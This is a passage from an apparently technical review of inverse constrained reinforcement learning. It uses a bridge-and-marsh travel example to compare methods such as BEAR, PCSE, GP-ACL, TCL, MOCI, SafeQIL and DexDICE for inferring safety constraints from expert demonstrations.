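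A risk that is not justified for a single trip can be justified if the agent can use what it learns on later trips. Suppose the flood will last for 20 trips, the probability of a hazard is 10%, and the agent would survive the hazard but lose 76 points. One trip through the marsh loses 4 points on average. But if that trip reveals whether the hazard exists, the agent can then use the track 19 more times if it is safe or stay at home if it isn't. Over 20 trips, trying the marsh gains an average of $0.9 \times 80 - 0.1 \times 76 = 64.4$ points. A guide who already knew the answer would raise this to 72, so the agent should give up as many as 7.6 points to ask instead of finding out for itself. If the damage were 1,000 points, trying the marsh would lose 28 points on average, and asking would be the only sensible way to learn.

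Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) argue in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* that existing algorithms can produce both errors. They trace the problem to scoring a whole trajectory by multiplying the feasibility of each step, as the method of Anwar and colleagues does. This penalises long trajectories heavily. For example, 100 steps that each have a feasibility of 0.99 have a total feasibility of about 0.37. A single unfamiliar step can also bring the product close to zero, after which the agent has little to gain from returning to safe states.

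High rewards can cause the opposite error. In the maximum entropy model, a step with a feasibility of 0.5 halves a trajectory's weight, but each extra point of reward multiplies that weight by 2.72. A shortcut with one such doubtful step therefore ends up with more weight than a familiar route if it gains one extra point.

### How mistakes reach the inferred cost

In the flood example, one trip through the marsh reveals the hazard. Exploration in ICRL is usually less direct, because the learner receives no signal when it breaks a constraint. In Yue and colleagues' work, the learner has to infer the costs from the known reward, the states its actions lead to, and the expert action it sees in each state it visits.

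The expert's action in an unfamiliar state can still show what is permitted there. Suppose the original detour is open and the learner has walked halfway across the marsh. Going on from there brings a total reward of 7, while turning back and taking the detour brings 6. If the expert would turn back, going on has an advantage of +1, so something must forbid it. If the expert would go on, the second half of the track is permitted. The traveller's choice at the fork doesn't show which is true.

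The learner estimates the transition rule and the expert's policy by counting what it sees. Call the estimates $\hat P$ and $\hat\pi_E$. Yue and colleagues prove that for each cost function $c$ in their feasible set, there is a cost function $\hat c$ that fits the estimates and differs from it by at most

$$|c-\hat c| \;\le\; \gamma\,\big|(P-\hat P)V^c\big| \;+\; \zeta\,\big|A^r-\hat A^r\big|$$

for each state-action pair. The term with $V^c$ measures mistakes about where an action leads, and so about the cost that follows it. It vanishes for hard constraints. The term with $\zeta$ measures mistakes about how much more reward an action brings than the expert's behaviour.

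The mistake about reward has two sources of its own:

$$\big|A^r-\hat A^r\big| \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\big|(\hat P-P)\hat V^r\big| \;+\; \frac{\gamma(1+\gamma)}{1-\gamma}\big|(\pi_E-\hat\pi_E)PV^r\big|.$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, the multipliers are 18 for the transition rule and about 17 for the expert's policy, so the learner needs good estimates of both. If it overestimates how easy the marsh is to cross and values the track at 9.5, it will infer a ban that may not exist. If it overestimates the traffic on the bridge and values the crossing at 8.5, it will miss the real ban.

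From these inequalities, Yue and colleagues derive a limit on the error for each pair after $k$ rounds of exploration:

$$U_k(s,a)=\min\left\{\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log\!\big(36\,|S||A|\,N^2/\delta\big)}{2N}},\; C_{\max}\right\}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of times the learner has tried the pair, or 1 if it never has, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $C_{\max}$ is the largest possible cost, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the limit fails. The constant $\sigma$ grows as the discount factor approaches 1 and as the smallest non-zero reward advantage shrinks.

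The limit is very loose in practice. Take a grid of 49 cells with eight actions, a discount factor of 0.9, rewards and costs of at most 1, a smallest advantage of 0.1 and 95% confidence. Then $\sigma$ is about 3,500, and the learner would have to try a single pair about 320 million times before $U_k$ fell below $C_{\max}$. The formula is therefore more useful for deciding where to explore next than for predicting how many samples a problem needs.

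### BEAR and PCSE

A learner that could test any pair at will would simply pick the one with the largest $U_k$. A robot has to travel there from its starting point, so it needs a policy that leads it through many uncertain pairs. Bounded Error Aggregate Reduction (BEAR) finds such a policy by treating uncertainty as a reward:

1. Calculate $U_k$ for every pair. At the start, all pairs have the maximum value.
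2. Replace the task's reward with $U_k$ and use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the policy that collects the most of it.
3. Follow this policy for a set number of episodes, recording the state that follows each action and the expert's action in each state.
4. Update the estimates and $U_k$. Stop if the largest $U_k$, divided by $1-\gamma$, is no more than the target accuracy $\eta$. Otherwise, return to step 2.

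Dividing by $1-\gamma$ allows for errors that add up along a trajectory. When the algorithm stops, Yue and colleagues guarantee with probability $1-\delta$ that each cost function in the true feasible set has a close counterpart in the estimated set, and vice versa. Two cost functions are close if their total costs are within $\eta$ of each other for the relevant optimal policies. The two-way match keeps the learner from missing a cost function in the true set or adding one unlike any in it.

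Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of samples BEAR needs is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\eta^2}.$$

Halving the permitted error therefore quadruples the bound, and doubling the number of states doubles it. Since $\sigma$ contains a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, the bound grows as $1/(1-\gamma)^6$, the same rate as in Yue and colleagues' later comparison with reward correction.

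BEAR explores the marsh as thoroughly as the bridge, which wastes samples if the only aim is to explain the expert's behaviour in the present task. Policy-Constrained Strategic Exploration (PCSE) uses the same loop but limits step 2 to policies that meet two conditions in the estimated environment:

- **Cost:** the policy's estimated cost exceeds the lowest achievable cost by no more than the budget plus four times the current error, $4\eta_k$.
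- **Reward:** the policy earns about as much as the best policy under the current constraint, or more, since a policy that earns more than the expert must contain a violation.

PCSE finds the policy that accumulates the most uncertainty within these limits, using one Lagrange multiplier per limit. It measures its accuracy only over these candidate policies, so it can stop even if it is still uncertain about state-action pairs that none of them would use.

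The reward condition in the 2024 version of the paper contains a mistake. It requires a candidate to earn at least $R_k$ more than the estimated best policy, where $R_k$ is an allowance for model error that shrinks towards zero. Yue and colleagues claim that the truly optimal policy always remains a candidate, but their proof shows only that every candidate earns at least as much as that policy. With an allowance of 0.5 at the fork, a candidate would need a predicted reward of 9.5, which excludes always taking the detour. Subtracting the allowance instead of adding it would repair the claim, because the error terms in the same proof show that the optimal policy falls short by at most $R_k$.

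The condition keeps the bridge and excludes the marsh once the allowance is small, whichever sign is used. PCSE then saves samples by not exploring the marsh, but this leaves unanswered the question that matters after the flood.

The sample bound for PCSE is the smaller of BEAR's bound and

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,(6\eta'+\varepsilon)^2\,|S||A|}{\Delta^2\,\eta^2},$$

where $\eta'$ is the accuracy after the previous round, $\varepsilon$ is the constraint's budget and $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in expected cost between the best action and a worse one. Suppose the constraint is hard, the discount factor is 0.9, and the last round improves the accuracy from 0.2 to 0.1. BEAR's bound is then $10{,}000\,\sigma^2|S||A|$. If the gap is 0.5, the bound for PCSE is $576\,\sigma^2|S||A|$, about 17 times smaller. If the gap is 0.1, the new expression exceeds BEAR's bound, so PCSE has no proven advantage.

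The four gridworlds described earlier each had 7 by 7 cells. The agent started in a corner, could move in eight directions and had 50 steps to reach a goal worth 1 point. Each forbidden cell had a cost of 1. Yue and colleagues compared BEAR and PCSE with four common exploration strategies: choosing actions entirely at random, choosing randomly with a falling probability, favouring actions the learner had seldom tried, and favouring actions with a high optimistic estimate. The comparison used five random seeds and one exploration episode per round.

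All six strategies eventually reached similar performance, and PCSE needed the fewest samples. The researchers also applied PCSE to a maze with continuous positions and noisy observations. On their 2025 conference poster, Yue and colleagues report that PCSE recovered the true constraints better than six other methods. The maze result is evidence that the approach can work with continuous states, but the proofs cover only finite sets of states and actions.

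### Violations committed while learning

PCSE is efficient partly because it explores places where violations are likely. Its cost condition does little to prevent this at the start, when the learner has the least information. With a discount factor of 0.9 and costs of at most 1 per step, no policy's total cost can exceed 10, but the initial error of 10 makes the condition allow 40. Every policy therefore meets the condition in the first round, including one that always crosses the bridge.

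The same problem affects most ICRL methods that learn by interaction. At the fork, the maximum entropy learner initially crosses the bridge on 73% of its trips, so if it collected 100 real trips before its first update, about 73 would break the rule. Zhang and colleagues make this objection to ICRL in general, and add that methods designed to handle uncertainty, such as the one that uses confidence quantiles, still need new data from the environment.

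A simulator makes such violations harmless, but the learned constraint is then only as reliable as the simulator. If crossing a bridge takes longer in the simulator than in reality, the learner may conclude that the expert avoided the bridge because it was slow, and miss the constraint.

Most published violation rates do not measure the harm done during learning. Yue and colleagues, for example, plot the cost of the policy learned so far, which gradually approaches the expert's cost, but this leaves out the cost incurred by the exploration policies. For a physical robot, a designer would also need the total number of violations across all trials. Two methods whose violation rates fall steadily from 70% to zero would have the same final score, but one that takes 1,000 trips commits about 350 violations, while one that takes 100 trips commits about 35.

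One alternative is to avoid new trials, as the offline method of Quan and colleagues does. Zhang and colleagues object that collecting the recordings it needs can also be difficult or dangerous. Their own method avoids that danger by using imagined trips, but if the model that generates them is wrong, the robot faces the risk when it first uses the finished constraint instead of in its first trial.

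An agent could also start with a strict constraint and relax it gradually, at first allowing only the demonstrated routes and forbidding the bridge and the marsh. It would avoid the first 73 crossings, but it could not learn how much reward the bridge offers by traveling over it. If a map supplies that information, the agent can infer that the bridge is banned without crossing it. Otherwise, the bridge stays forbidden only because the agent started with that constraint.

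Relaxing a strict constraint by trial and error is also difficult in ICRL because the learner sees no costs. A robot that can sense soft ground could take one step into the marsh and retreat, but a robot without that sensor would learn only that the step was possible, and might conclude that the next one was too.

Papadopoulos and Vouros try to keep the agent cautious while it explores, with a method called SafeQIL. It doesn't recover a constraint. Instead, it learns a value for each state-action pair that combines expected reward with an estimate of safety. A classifier estimates how likely each state is to belong to the demonstrations, and the method uses this estimate in two ways:

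- **A penalty for unfamiliar states:** the less familiar a state is, the less of the task's reward the agent receives there, with a penalty taking its place. The value still includes what the agent can earn later, so an action that leads back to familiar ground is worth more than one that leads further away.
- **A limit on tempting values:** the method finds the demonstrated state closest to the unfamiliar one and estimates the value of the expert's action there. It then pushes the unfamiliar action's value down if it is higher than this estimate, but does not raise it if it is lower.

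At the fork, the demonstrated choice closest to the bridge is the detour, which has a value of 9. If the agent values the bridge at 10, the limit pulls that value towards 9, and the penalty lowers it further. The marsh has a value of only 4, so the limit doesn't affect it.

Unlike the product of feasibilities, this design gives an agent that has strayed a reason to return. The agent may still enter a forbidden state during training, before its values have adjusted, because the method learns from the agent's own trips as well as the demonstrations. Using familiarity as a measure of safety also repeats the cautious error after the flood, because the classifier would rate the marsh as unfamiliar whether or not it was dangerous.

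### Asking the expert to start somewhere else

The safest way to learn about the marsh is to ask someone who knows it. Yue and colleagues' learner receives the expert's action only in states the learner itself visits, so it has to walk into the marsh to get an answer. An observer who can choose where the expert starts and finishes can stay out of the marsh. The observer could ask the traveller to go from a farm on one side to a mill on the other, where the marsh track is the quickest route. The traveller's choice of route would settle the question, as the birdwatching trips did earlier, but the observer wouldn't have to wait for a useful trip to come up.

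*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* turns this idea into an algorithm for robots called GP-ACL. It represents the unknown constraint with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that provides a best guess at each point and a measure of how uncertain that guess is. Each round has five steps:

1. Find the points where the existing demonstrations press against the constraint, using the KKT conditions, and estimate which way the boundary faces there. Fit the Gaussian process to these points.
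2. Draw several plausible constraints from the fitted distribution.
3. On the boundary of each plausible constraint, find the point with the greatest uncertainty.
4. Choose a start and a goal on either side of that point, so that the shortest permitted path between them is likely to touch the boundary.
5. Ask the expert to travel between them, and add the demonstration to the data.

Step 4 matters because a path through open space shows only that the path itself is permitted, while a path that bends round an obstacle also reveals part of the obstacle's edge. The algorithm can't determine whether the boundary curves outwards or inwards at the chosen point, so it proposes two pairs, one along a line parallel to the estimated boundary and the other along a line perpendicular to it.

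The researchers compared GP-ACL with a version that picked starts and goals at random. The first three tests used a simulated unicycle with differently shaped obstacles. The fourth used a simulated quadcopter, which has 12 state variables, with an hourglass-shaped obstacle. The table gives the share of sampled points that each method wrongly classified as permitted or forbidden.

| Test | Points sampled | Chosen queries | Random queries |
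|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, obstacle 1 | 2,500 | 0.04% | 2.12% |
| Unicycle, obstacle 2 | 2,500 | 0% | 0.88% |
| Unicycle, obstacle 3 | 2,500 | 0.44% | 5.08% |
| Quadcopter | 27,000 | 0.81% | 5.77% |

Random queries already classified at least 94% of the points correctly, which left little room for improvement, but most of their mistakes were near the edges of obstacles, where a robot taking the shortest permitted path often travels. A mistake there is more likely to cause a collision than one deep inside an obstacle. GP-ACL also recovered obstacles more accurately for a robot arm with seven joints, both in simulation and on a physical arm. The researchers gave no accuracy figures for the arm because its seven-dimensional space is hard to sample.

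These results depend on an unusually helpful expert. In the simulations, the demonstrations came from an optimiser that had access to the true constraint, so it could respond to any number of queries without ever hitting an obstacle. The observer also had the robot's equations of motion and the expert's objective of keeping the path short.

Choosing starting points also carries some risk. GP-ACL normally accepts a proposed point if it estimates at least a 55% chance that the point is safe, and for one of the points in each right-angled pair the threshold drops to 30%. A start may therefore lie inside the forbidden region. A human expert who recognised this could refuse to start there, and the refusal would be evidence of a constraint, but an expert who trusted the algorithm could be hurt.

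GP-ACL queries the boundary where it is least certain, whether or not a future task will lead the agent there. A designer who can ask only a few questions might do better to consider both the uncertainty and the future tasks. The marsh is worth asking about if the detour floods every spring, but not if the detour is always open and no other task would lead the agent across the marsh.

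## When the reward is unknown or the expert imperfect

No matter how well an observer chooses the traveller's trips, inferring constraints from them still requires assuming that the traveller is maximising the nominal reward and is good at it. At the fork, either assumption can be false without changing any of the recorded trips.

### A toll, and a bridge the traveller has never heard of

Suppose the bridge charges a toll worth 2 points, which the observer left out of the nominal reward. The crossing is then worth only 8 to the traveller, who takes the detour, worth 9, and would do so even if nothing were forbidden. The observer still values the crossing at 10, so the reward-advantage test gives the bridge an advantage of +1 when its true advantage is −1, and ICRL infers a ban on the bridge.

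An expert's ignorance also leads the learner to infer a constraint that doesn't exist. A traveller who has just moved to the area may not know about the bridge, and so choose only between the detour and the marsh. The recordings look exactly like those of a traveller obeying a ban on the bridge. More recordings of the same trip don't help, because each one adds evidence for the false ban.

The three explanations do predict different behaviour when circumstances change:

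| What keeps the traveller off the bridge | Route if roadworks cut the detour's reward to 7 | Route if someone points out the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| A prohibition | Detour | Detour |
| A toll of 2 | Bridge, since 8 beats 7 | Detour |
| Ignorance | Detour | Bridge |

Neither change separates all three explanations. Demonstrations under several rewards, such as those Kim and colleagues use, can reveal a toll but not ignorance, because a traveller who doesn't know about the bridge won't cross it under any reward.

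An observer who learns of the toll may still infer a ban. With the bridge worth 8 and the alternative worth 9, the maximum entropy model predicts that a traveller who is free to cross will do so on about 27% of trips. A competent traveller never crosses, because the alternative is always better. Banning the bridge therefore still improves the fit by 0.31 per trip, well above Scobee and Sastry's threshold of 0.1. To avoid this error, the observer has to model the traveller's mistake rate correctly as well as the reward.

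### Learning the reward along with the constraint

If the reward is uncertain, an algorithm can try to learn it together with the constraint. Liu and Zhu did this in work from 2022 and 2023, which Liu and colleagues describe in their survey. They solve two nested problems. The inner one takes a candidate reward $r$ and looks for the cost function

$$c^*(r)=\arg\min_{c}\Big\{\max_{\pi}\big[J_{r-c}(\pi)+\mathcal{H}(\pi)\big]+J_c(\pi_E)\Big\},$$

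where $\mathcal{H}$ is the causal entropy. As in the methods for a known reward, the cost ends up where the reward would lead an agent but the expert did not go. The outer problem then adjusts the reward so that the resulting policy makes the expert's recorded actions as probable as possible.

When the reward $r$ is unknown, demonstrations can't separate it from the cost $c$, because the learner's policy depends only on the difference $r-c$. A bridge with a reward of 10 and a cost of 4 produces the same behaviour as a bridge with a reward of 6 and no cost, although only the first pair includes a constraint. Infinitely many other pairs fit the behaviour equally well.

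Liu and Zhu respond by assuming that the reward and the cost are both weighted sums of known features. They can then prove that each candidate reward has a single best cost function, and that the learned reward converges. But more than one pair of reward and cost functions may still fit the demonstrations. If "on the bridge" is a feature of both functions, the 4 points can be assigned to either one. A designer could remove this ambiguity by letting the reward depend only on travel time and the cost only on location, but the toll would then count as a constraint because of the designer's choice of features.

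Park and colleagues had simplified the reward more drastically in 2019. Their method cuts each demonstration into segments, assigns a reward only to each segment's destination, and then learns a separate constraint for each segment. This reward is much easier to learn, but it cannot represent a toll either.

### Splitting a learned reward in two

Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, make the designer's choice explicit. Their method, transferable constraint learning (TCL), requires a family of possible task rewards but not the reward itself. It works in four steps:

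1. Use inverse reinforcement learning to find one overall reward $r$ that explains the demonstrations.
2. Within the family, find the largest task reward $r_p$ whose policy stays as close as possible to the policy for $r$.
3. Treat whatever is left over as a cost, $c = r_p - r$.
4. In a new task, combine this cost with the new task's reward, and limit the cost at every step to the highest value found in the demonstrations.

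At the fork, the bridge would have a lower overall reward than the detour. If the family contains only rewards based on travel time, none of them can explain this shortfall, so TCL attributes it to the cost, whether the traveller is avoiding a toll or obeying a ban. TCL therefore requires knowing what the expert could care about instead of knowing the reward.

The split works well when that knowledge is right. Jang and colleagues tested TCL in three simulated tasks with 32 demonstrations each: carrying an object on a tray without tilting it more than 15 degrees, following a wall at a set distance, and wiping a curved surface with a set contact force. In new environments, TCL had the lowest violation rate of the six methods. On the tray task, they tested 6,000 environments with three kinds of object, and TCL succeeded in up to 89.1% of them. Other methods, including those of Anwar and colleagues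 and Gaurav and colleagues, did much worse when the object on the tray was new.

A separate test on 100 simulated reaching tasks suggests why. The costs that TCL inferred had almost no correlation with the true task reward, while the other methods' costs correlated strongly with it. The other methods had learned part of the old task as a constraint, which then interfered with the new task. Jang and colleagues also used TCL on a physical robot arm, which learned from 16 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object and then carried a T-shaped one.

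None of these experiments included anything like a toll. The simulated experts earned reward only for getting close to a goal, and the designers built the family of task rewards from the same positions and distances. The results show that TCL can separate a task from a constraint when the family is correct, but they don't show what it infers when the expert cares about something the family omits.

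### Rules that the expert sometimes breaks

The cost limit in TCL's last step permits everything in the demonstrations, so one careless action by the expert can raise the limit for every later task. A real prohibition then weakens or disappears, which is the opposite of the mistake about the toll.

Expert mistakes most affect methods that build a list of bans because, as with the greedy algorithm, a single violation is enough to make them miss a real ban. Collecting more data makes this more likely. If the traveller crosses a forbidden bridge by mistake on 1% of trips, the chance that the data contain at least one crossing is 18% with 20 recordings, 63% with 100 and almost 100% with 1,000.

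Treating the rule as a soft constraint keeps the traveller's crossings in the data but counts them as permitted. A cost of 1 on the bridge and a budget of 0.01 fit the recordings exactly. An agent that maximises reward will then use the whole budget by deliberately crossing on one trip in a hundred. If the bridge can collapse under a car, the traveller's crossings were lucky mistakes that nobody should repeat. The recordings alone don't show whether a crossing was a mistake or part of an allowance, so someone has to say which trips were bad.

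Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, have a person sort the demonstrations into groups, such as good, bad and very bad. The method assumes the person prefers any demonstration in a better group to any in a worse one. With 60 demonstrations in each of three groups, 180 labels produce 10,800 comparisons.

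The method learns whether each feature of the environment is a constraint and how large its penalty is. Like BICRL, it uses Markov chain Monte Carlo to search for values, in this case ones that explain the comparisons.

Comparisons show which trip is better but not by how much, so the person also gives a rough ratio of the gaps between groups. In one test, an agent moved through a plane with two forbidden regions, which carried penalties of 10 and 100 points. The method found both constraints from the groups alone. It estimated the penalties considerably better when it also used the ratio, which put the gap between bad and very bad trips at about four times the gap between good and bad ones. Papadimitriou and Brown assumed this ratio to match the true rewards, so the test doesn't show how well people can judge it.

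They also compared their method with that of Gaurav and colleagues on two simulated robots, each penalized for running past a fixed boundary. The table gives the average squared error in the boundary's estimated position.

| Robot and true boundary | Gaurav and colleagues | Papadimitriou and Brown |
|---|---|---|
| Half cheetah, 8 | 69.74 | 0.073 |
| Ant, 10 | 103.37 | 0.20 |

Taking square roots of the errors shows that the older method was off by about 8 and 10 units, which puts its boundary near the robot's starting point. The new one was off by less than half a unit and ran six to seven times faster. But the comparison is uneven, because the new method had 100 good demonstrations and 100 labelled as bad, while the older one treated all 200 of its demonstrations as good, including some that broke the constraint. Much of the difference may therefore come from the labels.

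The nominal reward must still be known. Whether ranking solves the toll problem depends on what the person judges. Someone who ranks trips by overall preference will put tolled crossings below detours, and the method will infer a penalty. But someone who judges only safety will put both in the same group, and the method doesn't compare trips within a group. Ranking can also correct for ignorance, because a person who watches a recording of a bridge crossing learns that the bridge exists. This requires that somebody has already crossed the bridge and that the recordings include the crossing.

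### Experts who differ from each other

Recordings from many people also pose a problem, because the same action may be allowed for some of them and forbidden for others. Suppose the bridge has a weight limit that allows cars but not lorries. An algorithm that pools all the trips will infer from the cars' crossings that lorries may cross too.

In 2023, Qiao and colleagues introduced a method that learns a separate constraint for each type of expert. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, it first models how often each type visits each state-action pair, without labels showing which type produced which trajectory. It then assigns each trajectory to the type most likely to have produced it, and learns a feasibility function for each type from that type's trajectories. Each type's learner policy gets a bonus for behaving recognisably like that type, which keeps the types from merging.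 Papadopoulos and Vouros write that the method improved the recovered constraints and the resulting behaviour in discrete and continuous environments.

The method assumes that everyone pursues the same known reward. Shah and colleagues make the opposite assumption in their 2026 method, Multi-Objective Constraint Inference (MOCI), where the experts share one hard constraint but want different things. MOCI doesn't know the rewards, only the features they depend on, and it repeats three steps:

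1. For each trip, calculate the probability that each type of expert made it. If a trip is nine times as likely under the first type's preferences as under the second's, and the types are equally common, it counts 90% towards the first.
2. Update each type's preferences to fit the trips it probably made.
3. Add bans with Scobee and Sastry's greedy procedure, scoring each ban by how much it improves the fit across all the experts.

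The choice between these assumptions matters in the lorry example. Qiao and colleagues' method could infer that lorries are not allowed to cross the bridge. Because cars cross it, MOCI would treat the bridge as permitted to everyone and attribute the lorry drivers' detours to a dislike of bridges. If the reward for crossing then rose, an agent driving a lorry would take the bridge.

Shah and colleagues tested MOCI on small grids with grass, rocks, ordinary ground and forbidden water. One expert preferred grass and the other rocks, and each supplied ten trips. On a 5-by-5 grid, the mean squared error of the inferred constraint was 0.027 for MOCI, 0.25 for the method of McPherson and colleagues, and 0.36 for that of Anwar and colleagues. If each cell is simply permitted or forbidden, these errors correspond to less than one, about six and nine wrong cells out of 25, respectively.

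Modelling two types of expert explains little of this advantage. Over 50 runs, a version of MOCI that assumed a single type had an error of 0.0267, against 0.0233 for the full version, and the results varied between runs by far more than this difference. The advantage probably comes mostly from learning the reward, which the two rival methods had to assume.

MOCI also makes both of the errors described above. It considers bans only on cells that no expert visited, so one reckless expert can remove a ban for everybody. It also wrongly banned some harmless cells that neither expert had reason to enter. Shah and colleagues warn that a low threshold makes the algorithm treat cells the experts merely disliked as banned, so when the reward is unknown, the toll problem becomes one of choosing a threshold. The designer must also decide in advance how many types of expert there are.

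### Aiming for safe behaviour without naming the constraint

If the reason for avoiding the bridge is so hard to establish, an agent might do better to copy the avoidance without inferring the reason. Lindner and colleagues' convex-hull method partly does this, since it needs no reward, but it still produces cost functions and budgets. Some methods from 2025 and 2026 skip the cost function.

The simplest method is SCOPIL, from *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025). It trains an agent to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its policy within a set distance of the expert's. In practice, the algorithm checks the probability the agent gives to the expert's actions in the demonstrated states, and enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier. A known theorem bounds the difference in cost between two policies that behave alike, so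 a close copy of a safe expert should be nearly as safe. Papadopoulos and Vouros caution that a small departure can still incur a high cost. The method also doesn't distinguish harmless departures from dangerous ones, so it limits both equally.

Papadopoulos and Vouros put SafeQIL, their 2026 method that lowers the value of unfamiliar states, through a harder test. They recorded 40 human demonstrations, made with a keyboard, for each of four simulated tasks. They then compared SafeQIL with the maximum entropy and variational methods, which, unlike SafeQIL, infer a constraint. Each cell below gives the average cost and then the average reward of a test run, over three random seeds.

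| Task | SafeQIL | Variational | No constraint | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among hazards | 34.2; 5.3 | 63.0; 21.9 | 49.2; 27.5 | 0; 11.4 |
| Circle inside a boundary | 29.3; 27.1 | 5.5; 26.3 | 392.2; 58.8 | 0; 24.3 |
| Press buttons | 70.1; −3.8 | 34.7; −14.1 | 299.3; 19.5 | 0; 14.1 |
| Push an object | 57.2; −0.6 | 55.8; −9.1 | 245.4; 1.5 | 0; 7.5 |

SafeQIL had a lower cost than the maximum entropy method on all four tasks, but a lower cost than the variational method only on the first. On the second, the variational method earned about the same reward as SafeQIL at a fifth of the cost. Both methods earned negative rewards on the last two, so neither learned to do those tasks. The human demonstrators incurred no cost, and no algorithm matched that on any task. These results give no clear reason to choose between inferring a constraint and learning without one.

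Another check removed SafeQIL's upper limit on the value of unfamiliar actions. On the first task, the average cost fell from 34.2 to 29.0 but varied five times as much between seeds. The limit seems to make the results steadier without making them safer on average.

Both SCOPIL and SafeQIL need to observe the reward and try out actions in the environment. Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), in *DexDICE*, do without either by using two sets of demonstrations. One comes from experts who are safe but perhaps slow, and the other from experts who perform well but may break the rules. A larger set of unlabelled recordings shows how the environment responds to actions. With $\rho_S$ and $\rho_P$ for the shares of time that the safe and the high-performing experts spend on each state-action pair, the method solves

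$$\min_{\rho}\ \mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho(s,a)=0 \ \text{ wherever }\ \rho_S(s,a)=0.$$

The agent imitates the high performers as closely as it can, using only actions that the safe experts also take. Suppose a cautious traveller takes the marsh on seven trips out of ten and the detour on three, while a courier crosses the bridge on eight and takes the detour on two. DexDICE allows only the routes that the cautious traveller uses, regardless of how often, so it rules out the bridge. Since the courier never enters the marsh, the agent always takes the detour. If it copied the cautious traveller's frequencies instead, it would take the marsh on most trips.

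The method assumes that some policy can stay within what both groups do. This would fail if the courier always crossed the bridge, because the two sets would share no complete route. Seo and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the resulting policy is highly likely to avoid unsafe regions entirely. They also report that it clearly outperformed rival methods on a mobile robot trained from human demonstrations.

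Seo and colleagues present the method as a way to avoid recovering costs, but they note that the condition on $\rho$ is equivalent to a hard constraint with a cost on everything the safe experts never do. The method is therefore the cautious rule with a classifier that estimates the boundary. It infers nothing from the reward, so a toll can't mislead it about why the traveller stayed away. But it forbids a free bridge that the safe experts didn't know about, and a single violation among the safe demonstrations can make it permit a dangerous action.

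The recent methods compare as follows, including CF-KKT, which learns from safe data alone:

| Method | Is there a constraint to inspect? | Reward | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF-KKT (2026) | Yes, a learned function | Known | Safe, optimal demonstrations |
| MOCI (2026) | Yes, a list of forbidden states | Learned from known features | Demonstrations without violations, from a known number of expert types |
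| SCOPIL (2025) | No | Observed in training | Safe, near-optimal demonstrations and new trials |
| SafeQIL (2026) | No | Observed in training | Safe demonstrations and new trials |
| DexDICE (2026) | Only the estimated range of the safe experts | Not needed | Separate safe and high-performing demonstrations, plus unlabelled recordings |

An agent without an explicit constraint has no constraint to reuse in a task with a different reward. SafeQIL's values, for instance, mix the old task's reward with the estimate of safety, so they have to be relearned when the reward changes. Such an agent is also harder to correct. If MOCI's list includes the bridge, a local who reads it can explain that the bridge just has a toll, and the designer can delete that entry. SafeQIL may avoid the bridge for the same mistaken reason, but the mistake is spread across the values of many states, so the designer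 can't fix it by deleting one entry.

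## What the learned constraint marks: danger, or the point of no return

A designer who inspects a learned constraint needs to know whether it forbids a state because the agent has already failed there or because the agent is bound to fail from there. The failure set is the set of states in which the agent has already failed. For a car driving towards a wall, it contains only the states where the car touches the wall. A sensible driver also avoids states where the car is too close to the wall to stop at its current speed. Together with the failure set, these states make up the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which the agent can no longer avoid failure.

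The size of the tube depends on the brakes. A car travelling at speed $v$ that brakes at a constant rate $b$ needs a distance of $v^2/2b$ to stop:

| Speed | Braking at 5 m/s² | Braking at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 6.25 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 25 m |
| 30 m/s | 90 m | 56.25 m |

At 20 m/s and 30 metres from the wall, the car with weaker brakes is certain to crash, while the car with stronger brakes can stop with 5 metres to spare. An observer who records competent drivers of both cars may therefore see the car with stronger brakes in this state but never the one with weaker brakes, although the wall is the same for both.

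The highway constraint that Gaurav and colleagues learned similarly required faster cars to keep a larger gap, although the separation at which two cars collide doesn't depend on their speed.

### Why demonstrations cannot separate the two

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues argue in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that ICRL recovers the tube rather than the failure set. They first prove that an expert who avoids only the failure set has the same optimal policies as one who avoids the whole tube. Every path from the tube ends at the wall, so a policy that never hits the wall must also stay out of the tube. The converse holds because the wall is part of the tube. We therefore can't tell from one car's demonstrations which of the two sets its driver was trying to avoid.

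This argument relies on a strict definition of the tube, which includes any state where the worst possible disturbance, such as a gust of wind, would force a failure. An expert who meets only ordinary gusts may pass through such a state without failing, and the recordings would then show it as permitted.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal version of the algorithm, in which expert and learner both maximise reward plus an entropy bonus. The first learner has no constraint, so the bonus makes it visit every state at least occasionally. The expert visits every state outside the tube. With $\rho_L(s)$ and $\rho_E(s)$ for the shares of time that the learner and the expert spend in state $s$, an ideal classifier gives the state a score of

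$$\hat c(s) = \log\frac{\rho_L(s)}{\rho_E(s)}.$$

The score is infinite inside the tube, where $\rho_E$ is zero, and finite everywhere else, so a single round is enough to identify the tube exactly.

The result depends on the algorithm as well as the demonstrations. This classifier has no sparsity term, so it marks everything the expert never visits. An algorithm that searches for a minimal constraint could return the wall alone, since that explains the same driving with fewer forbidden states. The theorem applies most strongly to methods that tend to return the cautious rule.

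It also needs an expert who visits every safe state, including those reached only by acting suboptimally, because the classifier would otherwise include in the tube harmless states that no expert visited. Qadri and colleagues accept that this coverage is hard to guarantee in practice, but point out that pooling demonstrations from many tasks can supply it if the tasks share the same dynamics and constraint.

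### Two simulated cars

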